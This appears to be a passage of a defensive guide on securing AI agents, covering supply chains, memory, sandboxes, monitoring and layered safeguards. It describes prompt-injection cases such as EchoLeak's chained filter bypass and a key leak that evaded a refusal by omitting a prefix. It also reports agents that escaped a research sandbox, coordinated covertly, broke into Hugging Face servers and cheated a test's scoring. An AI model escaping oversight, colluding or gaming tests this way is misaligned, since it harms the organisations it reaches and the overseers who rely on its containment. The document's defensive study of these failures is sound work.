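An agent's supply chain consists of the models, tools, software packages and data that its developer gets from others. A hostile component often doesn't need to escape from a sandbox, because the developer has already given it access. For instance, a counterfeit connector for the mail service Postmark could copy messages to an attacker while working normally. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can both run hostile code and return hostile instructions to the model.

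ATLAS recommends checking components before they run. One check (M0014) uses a checksum, a short value that software calculates from a file. Changing even one letter in the file almost certainly changes the checksum, so a developer can detect changes to a downloaded model by comparing its checksum with the one its maker published. An attacker who controls the maker's website could replace both the model and the published checksum. A code signature (M0013) is harder to fake because the maker creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

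Both checks establish that a file is the one its maker released, but not that it is safe. In July 2025 someone used a GitHub access token with overly broad rights to add malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. Amazon included the code in an official release four days later. According to MITRE, the code was meant to start an agent with orders to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running. Checking the signature would not have exposed the code, because Amazon itself had published the release.

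Signing also gives attackers a reason to steal the secret key. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports that a compromised open-source package got onto two computers inside OpenAI. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or compromised its production systems. It still changed the certificates for its Mac applications and set users a deadline to update, so that nobody could pass off other software as OpenAI's.

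Developers commonly store AI models in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. MITRE recommends scanning these files for unsafe calls, using a scanner that also works on damaged files, because attackers may corrupt a file deliberately. A scanner can find a command to open a network connection, but it is much less likely to find a backdoor in the model's weights, which are only numbers.

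Plain-text instructions are another weak point. Many agents can load "skills", which are packages of instructions for a particular job. O'Reilly published a poisoned skill for ClawdBot in a public registry, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. It only warned them of the danger, but it could have taken over their computers. Some developers therefore offer a directory of vetted tools, and the Frontier Model Forum says companies can test anything from outside the directory in a sandbox before giving it real data. That test can miss a tool that becomes harmful only after a later update.

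An AI bill of materials (M0023) helps once someone has discovered a problem. For the office assistant, it would list the exact version of the model, each tool, each software package and the data used to build the system. If a researcher reports a flaw in one package, the company can look up which of its agents contain it. Dataset provenance (M0025) records where each training dataset came from and every change to it. A model builder who learns that a source was poisoned can find the models trained on it.

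MITRE wants developers to sign these records too, because an attacker who can edit them can hide a component. The records don't block anything by themselves, and they are only useful if someone updates them when the agent changes, which is hard when the agent can add tools while it works.

### Protecting what an agent remembers

Starting from a clean image removes the files from the last run, but an agent's memory is meant to persist between runs. In February 2026, HiddenLayer demonstrated how an attacker can exploit this on OpenClaw (formerly ClawdBot). A web page caused the assistant to run a script that added instructions to its future system prompts, which gave the attacker a lasting way to send it commands.

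MITRE's entry on memory hardening (M0031) covers saved preferences, conversation summaries, chat history and anything else the agent keeps. Suppose the stranger's email tries to save a false preference in the office assistant's memory: "Anna wants copies of all invoices sent to this address". The measures would work as follows.

1. **Access control.** The memory store checks which component is writing, and for which user and session. A session that summarises unknown senders' mail might have no right to save preferences.
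2. **Provenance.** If the entry gets in anyway, the store records that it came from the stranger's email and not from Anna.
3. **Limits and auditing.** The store caps its size and the number of updates, and deletes old entries on a schedule. It also logs reads and writes, so that staff can notice a burst of updates or an agent that keeps rewriting its own memories.
4. **Recovery.** When the company discovers the false preference, it quarantines every entry from that email or restores an earlier version.

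Access control protects an agent's memory less well than an ordinary database, because the agent often writes its own memories. If a malicious email tricks the agent into saving text, the write comes from an authorised component acting for the right user, so access control allows it. A provenance record helps only if it traces the saved text back to the email, which requires labels like those FIDES attaches to data.

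Rollback also has drawbacks. Restoring Monday's memory deletes what Anna taught the assistant on Tuesday, and it can't take back invoices the assistant has already sent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker may change an agent's memory gradually, which is hard to detect, and that the agent may keep acting on a false entry long after its source has disappeared. Nobody may then know which earlier version is safe. Baek and colleagues found many tests of memory attacks but less coverage of threats, such as this one, that persist or develop over long periods.

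### Ceilings on work and spending

MITRE added its entry on resource consumption (M0036) on 31 July 2026. An attacker can make an agent waste money, a goal Dehghantanha calls "Denial of Cash". An agent can also waste money without an attacker if it keeps retrying a task it can't finish.

Delegation makes the waste grow quickly. If every agent starts b helpers, down to a depth of d, there are 1 + b + b² + … + b^d agents in total. With five helpers each, the total is 6 agents for a depth of one, 31 for two, 156 for three and 781 for four. If each of the 781 makes 20 tool calls, one request from Anna causes 15,620 calls without any single agent doing anything unusual.

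MITRE therefore recommends limits on the whole workflow as well as on each part. These limits cover running time, the length of inputs and outputs, retries, tool calls, parallel tasks, delegation depth and spending. For example, all the helpers working on Anna's request might share a total budget of five dollars. A circuit breaker, which stops further calls after repeated failures, can end a loop before the budget runs out. The agent also needs a safe way to stop, or it might leave a folder half moved.

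Limits on how many requests a user may send (M0004) wouldn't catch this, because Anna sent only one. Resource limits do little against theft, because finding an invoice and forwarding it takes only a few small calls, well within any limit that would let the assistant do useful work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate escaped its research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

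The sandbox had many of the features described above. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. The agents could not contact public package sites. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox.

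Agents used the package service to get out of their isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs appeared in May, when agents in training runs left one another messages through the service. OpenAI had given them a shared login that allowed this, so they didn't need a security flaw. Some agents reached the internet later that month. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board and internet access again.

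On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked it. It then got past those controls through flaws in the package service, the one connection that OpenAI had deliberately left open.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

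Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the records missed some of the activity and the researchers had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

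The agents seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal its answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained their flags by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

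Isolating agents from each other turned out to matter as much as isolating them from the internet, because one agent that found a way out could tell the others. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. Testing the sandbox with a single agent would probably not have revealed a way out.

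Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents didn't need access to a caching proxy, which would make the break-in largely a design error. OpenAI says that some of its tasks needed packages or web access, and that the rules reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Installing the packages in advance would have closed this route. But an agent doing useful work usually needs some outside service, and that service may also have unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

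OpenAI has since introduced stricter sandboxes and network controls, designed so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet. It is also building automated attacks to test these boundaries continuously.

### A hardened network and a stronger model

The July agents could share what they learned. A December test measured what a newer model can do without human help. UK AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, a simulation of a small and weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

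Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run.

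Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier: UK AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Without that extra access, the success rate might have been lower. Even with it, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%.

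The absence of defenders in the test probably matters most for a company that wants to apply the result to itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, long enough for an alert security team to notice and disconnect it. That run cost only about $50, so a spending limit low enough to stop it would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

Zero Energy tests breaking into a network, whereas a sandbox has to stop a program from breaking out, but the skills overlap because both involve finding a flaw in a barrier and using it to reach the next machine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another evaluation, on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite, so some barriers still hold. But a sandbox that contained last year's model needs to be retested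 before it is relied on to contain this year's. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### What isolation cannot stop

A perfect sandbox would still let through whatever its rules permit. If the office assistant is allowed to send email, it can email an invoice to an outsider. An agent can also leak a secret by opening a link chosen by an attacker, if the address contains the secret. The Frontier Model Forum describes a partial remedy that lets the agent automatically open only addresses that are already publicly indexed. An address containing Anna's account number would not be indexed, so the agent could not open it automatically.

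A list of trusted destinations has the same weakness, because an attacker may use a trusted service too. In 2025 Microsoft investigated SesameOp, malware that received its commands through OpenAI's ordinary API and sent the stolen results back the same way. A company that uses OpenAI's models through the API has to allow connections to it, and a network rule that checks only the destination can't distinguish the malware's traffic from the company's own.

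Isolation also fails if someone can change its settings. In a demonstration on OpenClaw, one click on a malicious link let an attacker take over the assistant's control interface. MITRE reports that the attacker could then switch off user confirmation and make the assistant run commands on the host machine, outside its container. Preventing the agent from changing its isolation settings is therefore not enough if someone can still change them through the control interface.

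Other configuration faults are simple mistakes, such as a shared login with too many rights or a folder that someone made visible for a test and forgot to hide again. The written rules may look correct even though the running system doesn't follow them. A developer can find many of these faults by using a harmless program to try to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, and by repeating the test whenever the settings change.

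## Monitoring measures: records, detection and response

At 9:14 on a Thursday, Anna asks the office assistant to summarise her morning mail. One message contains the stranger's hidden instruction. The assistant searches the company's files for invoices and, at 9:15, emails three of them to an address it has never emailed before. Nothing blocks the email, because the assistant is allowed to send mail. The company's monitoring determines whether it finds out, and how soon.

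### What to record

Telemetry is recorded activity that someone can use to reconstruct what an agent did. The table below applies the list in MITRE's logging entry (M0024) to Thursday's message.

| What to log | The record from Thursday | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Anna's request and the full text of the emails | Whether Anna asked for the invoices to go out |
| Outputs | The summary Anna received | Whether it mentioned the invoices |
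| Intermediate steps and decisions | The plan the model wrote after reading the emails | Where the assistant departed from the request |
| Data access | Three invoice files, opened at 9:14 | What left the company |
| Tool use and installation commands | A file search, then a message with its recipient and attachments | Where the invoices went |
| Identity | The assistant's own account, acting for Anna | Which access to revoke |

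An ordinary mail server log would contain only the sender, recipient, time and size of the message. The entry would look the same if Anna had asked the assistant to send the invoices to a new accountant. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Uber, where they built a monitoring system for AI agents on employees' laptops. Standard security software records that a program wrote a file or contacted a server, but not the request that led to it. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads the user's private keys and contacts an outside server. An analyst needs the user's request to see that these actions don't fit the task.

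*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested how well AI agents can be detected from behaviour alone. An agent and a "behavioural twin" ran the same script with the same pattern of connections, but only the agent connected to a language model. Rules based only on behaviour could only flag both or neither.

The records must also connect events that happen far apart. Baek and colleagues point out that an attack can enter through a tool, persist in memory and cause an unauthorised action later. If the stranger's email had planted a false preference on Monday, an investigator could not tell from Thursday's records alone why the invoices went out. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends using identifiers to link records across agents and sessions, and recording which tool calls came before and after each call.

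OWASP also wants the logs stored where the agent cannot modify them and where tampering can be detected. One method in the *Mitigation Catalog* is to give each entry a hash, or checksum, of the previous one. If someone alters the 9:15 entry, its hash no longer matches the value in the next entry. Hashes cannot reveal an action that nobody logged, so the catalogue also recommends comparing the log with other systems. For example, if the mail server sent 41 messages for the assistant but the log contains only 40, one is missing from the log.

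Uber's program collects records from the files that three coding tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) leave on each laptop. It runs once an hour, and each run takes about a fifth of a second. A gateway that intercepts the agent's network traffic would be easier to build, but Li and colleagues found that it captures only part of the context and requires changes to the tools.

### Ways to notice a harmful action

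A rule-based alert goes off when recorded events match a written pattern. The company could ask for an alert whenever the assistant reads mail from an unknown sender and then sends an attachment to a new address within ten minutes. That rule would catch Thursday's message. Rules take little compute, and a reviewer can see why one fired. OWASP suggests alerts for unusual sequences of actions and for agents that repeatedly request actions they aren't allowed to take.

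Detection rules work best for patterns that people already know. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Elastic, a security software company, matched its existing rules to each stage of the attack, from the first code execution to the theft of credentials. Conventional rules may therefore catch much of what a hostile agent does to servers. But Elastic matched them after the attack was public, and the matching doesn't show how many false alarms the rules would have raised that week.

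Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. If the assistant normally sends four messages a day outside the company, almost all to known customers, three invoices to a new address stand out. But honest work is often new too, and the assistant may behave unusually because Anna has started a new project or the vendor has updated the model. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists gradual changes in a model's behaviour as a monitoring challenge. In a comparison of detectors for ordinary computer systems, *ProvAgent* (2026) found that one strict detector missed nearly all real attacks, while four others detected some but overwhelmed analysts with false alarms. Its own detector did better by learning what is normal for each identity separately.

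A second language model can judge whether the assistant's actions fit the request, which fixed rules do poorly. Uber's system does this in two stages. A quick check looks at every session and sends doubtful ones to a slower model, which investigates and can read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up known attacks and consult company policy. When Li and colleagues removed access to the source code, the share of test attacks the system detected fell from 67% to 57%. Removing the policies made almost no difference, perhaps because most of the test attacks were plainly wrong under any policy.

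Decoys can detect intruders without a judgement about what is normal. A honeytoken is a fake asset, such as a password, that no legitimate task would use, so *PHANTOM* (2026) treats any use of one as a reliable sign of trouble. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the odds of catching an intruder who takes one credential at random. With m real credentials and k decoys, the intruder picks a decoy with probability k/(m+k), and the chance of a catch is that probability multiplied by the chance that the alarm detects the decoy. If there are three real credentials and the alarm always works, one decoy gives a 25% chance and nine give 75%. The odds can fall sharply if the intruder can tell which credentials are real, so decoys should look like the company's own. In the tests in *PHANTOM*, scanning tools would flag 39% of decoys made from a standard template but 13% of those tailored to the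 organisation.

The stranger on Thursday wanted invoices, so a decoy password would not have helped. The company could instead add a fake invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. The assistant might open that file for a legitimate reason, such as adding up the month's bills, so the alarm should go off when the file leaves the company, not when the assistant reads it.

### Why most alerts are false

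The false alarms of the assistant's mail filter already outnumbered the attacks it caught, and harmful runs by an agent are probably much rarer than hostile emails. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

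Of 10,094 alerts, 95 are true, or about one in 106. In general, the share of alerts that are true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of runs that are harmful, d is the share of harmful runs the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless runs it flags.

| Harmful runs | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
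| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 2 |

Detecting every case of harm would hardly help the people who read the alerts. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make the share of alerts that are true about nine times as large, and monitoring for a more frequent kind of harm would increase that share even more.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, a reviewer spends almost nine hours on 106 alerts to find one harmful run, and may still misjudge that run. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced security analysts recognise about 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At the middle of those ranges, they would confirm 83 of the 95 true alerts and pass on about 2,500 false ones, so only one in 31 of the cases they passed on would be real.

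Those figures describe analysts whose job is to look for attacks. People who check actions in the middle of other work do far worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study of 1,053 professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, in which the company replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than they would at work, but the decline during a session suggests that repetition itself dulls attention.

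A company should plan around its reviewers' limited attention. It can merge the alerts from one session into a single case, put the worst cases first, and insert known harmful examples to measure how many the reviewers catch. The *Mitigation Catalog* recommends slowing the agents down automatically when the review queue grows too long.

### Blocking an action or explaining it afterwards

If records are collected hourly, as at Uber, the record of Thursday's message might not reach the detector until 10:00. Even if an analyst looks at the alert immediately, the stranger has had the invoices for 45 minutes. The analyst can use the records to work out how the theft happened and help prevent the next one, but can't use them to recover the invoices. If the assistant had only moved the files to the wrong folder, someone could have moved them back at 10:00 with little harm done.

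Irreversible actions therefore need a check that runs before the action and can block it. Uber's system detected hundreds of cases in which employees or agents had shared credentials outside the company's network, but the credential had often leaked by the time an alert appeared, and there were too many alerts to review by hand. So Uber added a small program that searches each prompt for text resembling a password or key and can block the prompt before it goes out. Of 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. Li and colleagues say such simple checks suit secrets with a recognisable form but fail when the detector has to understand what a tool does.

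Claude Code checks a wider range of actions and can block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the next action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse might sway it. A fast filter that leans towards blocking runs first, and the model reasons at length only about what the filter flags.

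This second look reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

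Most of these blocks would also be false if harm were rare. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest is right about once in 49 blocks. But no person has to read these alerts. The agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. Human approval before an action is the same kind of check with a person as the detector, so each false alarm takes up that person's time.

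Checking every tool call in advance would be slow. In tests, Uber's detector took 18.5 seconds per task on average, and about 30 seconds when it investigated fully. If the assistant waited that long before every call, Anna would soon switch the check off. As with approvals, the company can reserve advance checks for the few messages that leave the company and use the records to review the other calls afterwards.

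### Rates measured in practice

Li and colleagues give some of the few published results from everyday use. By the time of their paper, Uber's system, called ADR, had run for more than ten months, had reached over 7,200 computers and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Human analysts labelled the sessions it sent them:

- 34% were real problems, most often exposed credentials.
- 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mainly by Uber's own security testers.
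- 49% were false alarms, largely long and complicated sessions such as the analysis of a big codebase.

One real problem in three alerts is far better than one in 106. The rate is higher partly because exposed credentials are fairly common at Uber, while other kinds of attack are extremely rare. Uber also set the system to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing more real problems. The labels don't show how many it missed, because analysts labelled only the sessions that the system flagged.

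Tests with known answers can measure misses. The following table compares ADR with Claude Code's auto mode.

| System and test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ADR, on tasks modelled on Uber's own use | 28 of 42 (67%) | 0 of 260 |
| ADR, on the prompt injections in AgentDojo | 38 of 38 | 3 of 55 (5%) |
| Auto mode, on actions from real use at Anthropic | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
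| Auto mode, on artificial attempts to send data out | 94% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Auto mode, on a stress test of unclear permissions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

On the first test, three rival detectors caught between 8 and 17 of the 42 attacks and flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. ADR flagged no harmless tasks, but zero false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The 52 cases from Anthropic are also a small sample, so the true share caught could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 92%.

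Auto mode did much worse in the stress test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that the test's designers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that the detector had to work out exactly what the user had allowed. Some of the missed actions were of a type that auto mode allows without review by the second model, but the second model still missed 70% of the forbidden actions that did need its decision. The result applies to vague requests with dangerous alternatives nearby, and a company whose employees write such requests should expect results closer to the stress test's than to Anthropic's.

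Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the study of human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic added more information about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned these tests. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

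### Responding to an incident

Suppose a rule raises an alert about the invoices at 9:16. The response has several parts.

1. **Pause the agent.** The company stops the assistant but keeps its records and memory as evidence. The *Mitigation Catalog* also suggests redirecting a suspect agent's messages to a monitored sandbox.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The company cancels the assistant's token and any open sessions. Anna can keep working because the assistant has its own identity. If the assistant had read other passwords or keys, the company would replace those too.
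3. **Find the extent.** Staff search the logs for the same email in other inboxes and for other messages to the stranger's address.
4. **Restore data.** They remove anything the email added to the assistant's memory, undo changes to files, and recheck decisions that relied on false information.
5. **Report.** The company tells the customers named in the invoices, who may soon receive forged payment requests, and informs the authorities where the law requires it.

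Hugging Face had to do most of this on a larger scale in July 2026. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, OpenAI's agents took their first action there at 2:28 UTC on 9 July and their last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorting the company's security telemetry exposed the break-in by connecting several signals. The responders then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and rebuilt the timeline in hours, which would normally have taken days.

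The company closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised servers and reported the attack to law enforcement. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. The company's public notice on 16 July advised users to replace their access tokens. Such notices give catalogue makers new cases to study.

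Detection worked, but the attack still lasted four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Its staff also lost time because the commercial models they first tried refused to analyse the attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. They recommend having such a model ready before an incident.

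Software can respond faster than people, but it can also act on a false alarm. *OpenSec* (2026) warns that a model may classify 94% of alerts correctly and still shut systems down in response to almost all of them. In the simulated incident it describes, GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth step, before the attacker had reached other machines, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. Acting early limits an attack but leaves less time to confirm that it is real. The same test of reversibility helps here. Anna can restart the assistant in a minute, so the company can let software pause it on weak evidence and leave the decision to wipe a server to a person.

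### Limits of monitoring

Records cover only the agents that the company knows about and whose activity it can read. Uber's deployment covers company MacBooks and three coding tools, so it collects nothing when an employee runs another agent on a private computer.

The records are also sensitive. To explain Thursday's message, the company has to keep the text of Anna's emails and requests, which may include medical appointments or complaints about her manager. Anyone who stole the log would have much of what the assistant had read. Uber removes passwords from its records where it can, encrypts the data, limits access to security staff and keeps the records for 13 months. Deleting the records sooner would protect employees better but could erase the start of a slow attack before anyone noticed it.

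Analysis by a language model adds a modest cost. ADR cost 2.4 cents per test task, so 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240 if the average session is similar to a test task. Paying analysts to spend a day on 100 alerts can easily cost more.

Models now often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes their observed behaviour a weaker guide to what they will do at other times.

Harmful actions that look like ordinary work are the hardest to detect. In its test, ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that misused permissions the agent already had. An honest mistake can be even harder to detect than an attack. When the assistant sends the contract details to the wrong Mike, the message looks normal because Anna asked for a message to Mike, the address is in her address book, and the assistant has written to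 him before. A second model might prompt a check on which Mike she meant if the request or the contract gives a clue. Otherwise, the company will probably learn of the mistake when one of the Mikes asks about the contract.

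## How the layers work together, and when they fail together

For the stranger to get Anna's invoices, something has to go wrong in every layer. The model obeys the hidden instruction, the permission rules allow the message, the network lets it out, and nobody notices in time to stop it. If F₁ to F₄ stand for these four failures, the chance of harm from one hostile email is

P(harm) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

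The vertical bar means "given that", so P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance that the permission rules fail when the model has already obeyed the stranger. The table shows two worked examples of the formula with invented values.

| | Model and prompt | Permission | Environment | Monitoring | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| Later layers fail more often once the model has failed | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0189 |

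In 10,000 hostile emails, that means either 15 thefts or 189, about 13 times as many. Testing each layer separately wouldn't show which row applies. The permission rules can fail in 60% of the cases where the model has obeyed but in only 20% of all tests, because the model obeys so rarely that those cases add just three percentage points to the total.

Layers look very attractive on paper when their failures are assumed to be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safeguard that fails once in 100 cases with ten that each fail once in ten. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together once in ten billion cases. Without independence, we can be sure only that the layers all fail together no more often than the best one fails alone, which is 5% in the table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends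 layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

A layer adds no protection against a harm it can't stop. For example, a message sent to the wrong Mike passes both the permission rules and the network limits. Both of those factors are 1, so the company has two layers against this mistake instead of four.

### Shared causes of failure

Some attacks are harder than others for every defence. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of hostile emails. If they fail independently, 1% of the emails get past both. Now suppose nine in ten hostile emails are crude, and each filter misses 2% of those, while one in ten is carefully written, and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but almost 7% of the emails get past both.

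*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts Eckhardt and Lee's finding that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently written programs fail together. It also describes a test of seven jailbreak defences around one open-weight model, including filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. In all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, the two defences tended to fail on the same attacks. The correlations ran from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always fail together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of the same kind of defences, 71% of the association between the defences' failures came from how easily the undefended model produced each harmful behaviour.

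Those defences all try to stop a model from writing something harmful. A rule that checks a recipient's address gives the same result however well the stranger writes, so its failures could be much less correlated with a filter's, though nobody seems to know how much less. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protections around an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance.

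Layers lose independence when one model is both agent and checker. If the company asks the office assistant's own model to review each message before it goes out, the wording that fooled the model the first time may fool it again. The model may also judge its own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used four sets of coding and tool-use tasks to test this. They had models judge the same action in the conversation where the model had produced it and in a new conversation where the user presented it. The models more often failed to report risky actions in the original conversation. Telling the model that the action was its own did not by itself cause the bias, so the company can reduce the problem by starting a new conversation for each check. It should also test the checker on actions that the model has just generated, because Khullar and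 colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples make a checker look more reliable than it is.

A checking model from another company helps less than expected, because models from different providers make correlated errors. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* adds that elaborately written wrong answers are especially likely to fool models acting as judges. In one setting, such answers raised the rate of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%.

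Otherwise independent layers can fail together if the same credential gives access to them. Suppose the office assistant's account can edit the list of permitted recipients and delete entries from the log. Whoever takes over that account can add an address, send the invoices and erase the record, so the permission and monitoring layers both fail. The approval layer fails too if the assistant can edit the file that lists which actions need approval.

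Two checks can also depend on the same clue. MITRE describes how Microsoft researchers extracted a secret key from a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on software projects. The sandbox covered the agent's commands but not its tool for reading files, which could reach the key. The researchers instructed the agent to omit the key's standard opening characters, which got it past both the model's own refusal and GitHub's scanner for leaked keys, presumably because both recognised keys by how they begin. Anthropic closed the gap in May 2026 by blocking access to the files concerned.

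Adding layers doesn't protect against a cause that disables all of them. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail in one case out of 10,000. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all four, they will all fail in about one case out of 100, and a fifth layer with the same weakness would lower that rate by almost nothing. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction of failures the beta factor, and estimate it for equipment such as backup pumps that share a power supply.

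Layers can fail together even without a common weakness, because an attacker can work through them one at a time. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an email worded as ordinary business text to get past the injection classifier. It then used a link format that Copilot's link removal missed, and sent the data out through a Microsoft Teams address that the content rules allowed. A random hostile email would have been very unlikely to hit all three of these separate gaps. An attacker who studies the product for weeks can find each gap in turn, so the later factors in the formula are much closer to 1.

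### Three cases from ATLAS

The table places three ATLAS case studies against the four layers. MITRE doesn't sort its cases this way, so the placement is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Could have stopped it | Could only have limited the harm | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft through a tool used by Cursor (AML.CS0045) | Permission; environment; less reliably, model and prompt | Monitoring | None |
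| Postmark email tool (AML.CS0053) | Environment | Permission; monitoring | Model and prompt |
| OpenClaw one-click compromise (AML.CS0050) | Permission | Environment; monitoring | Model and prompt |

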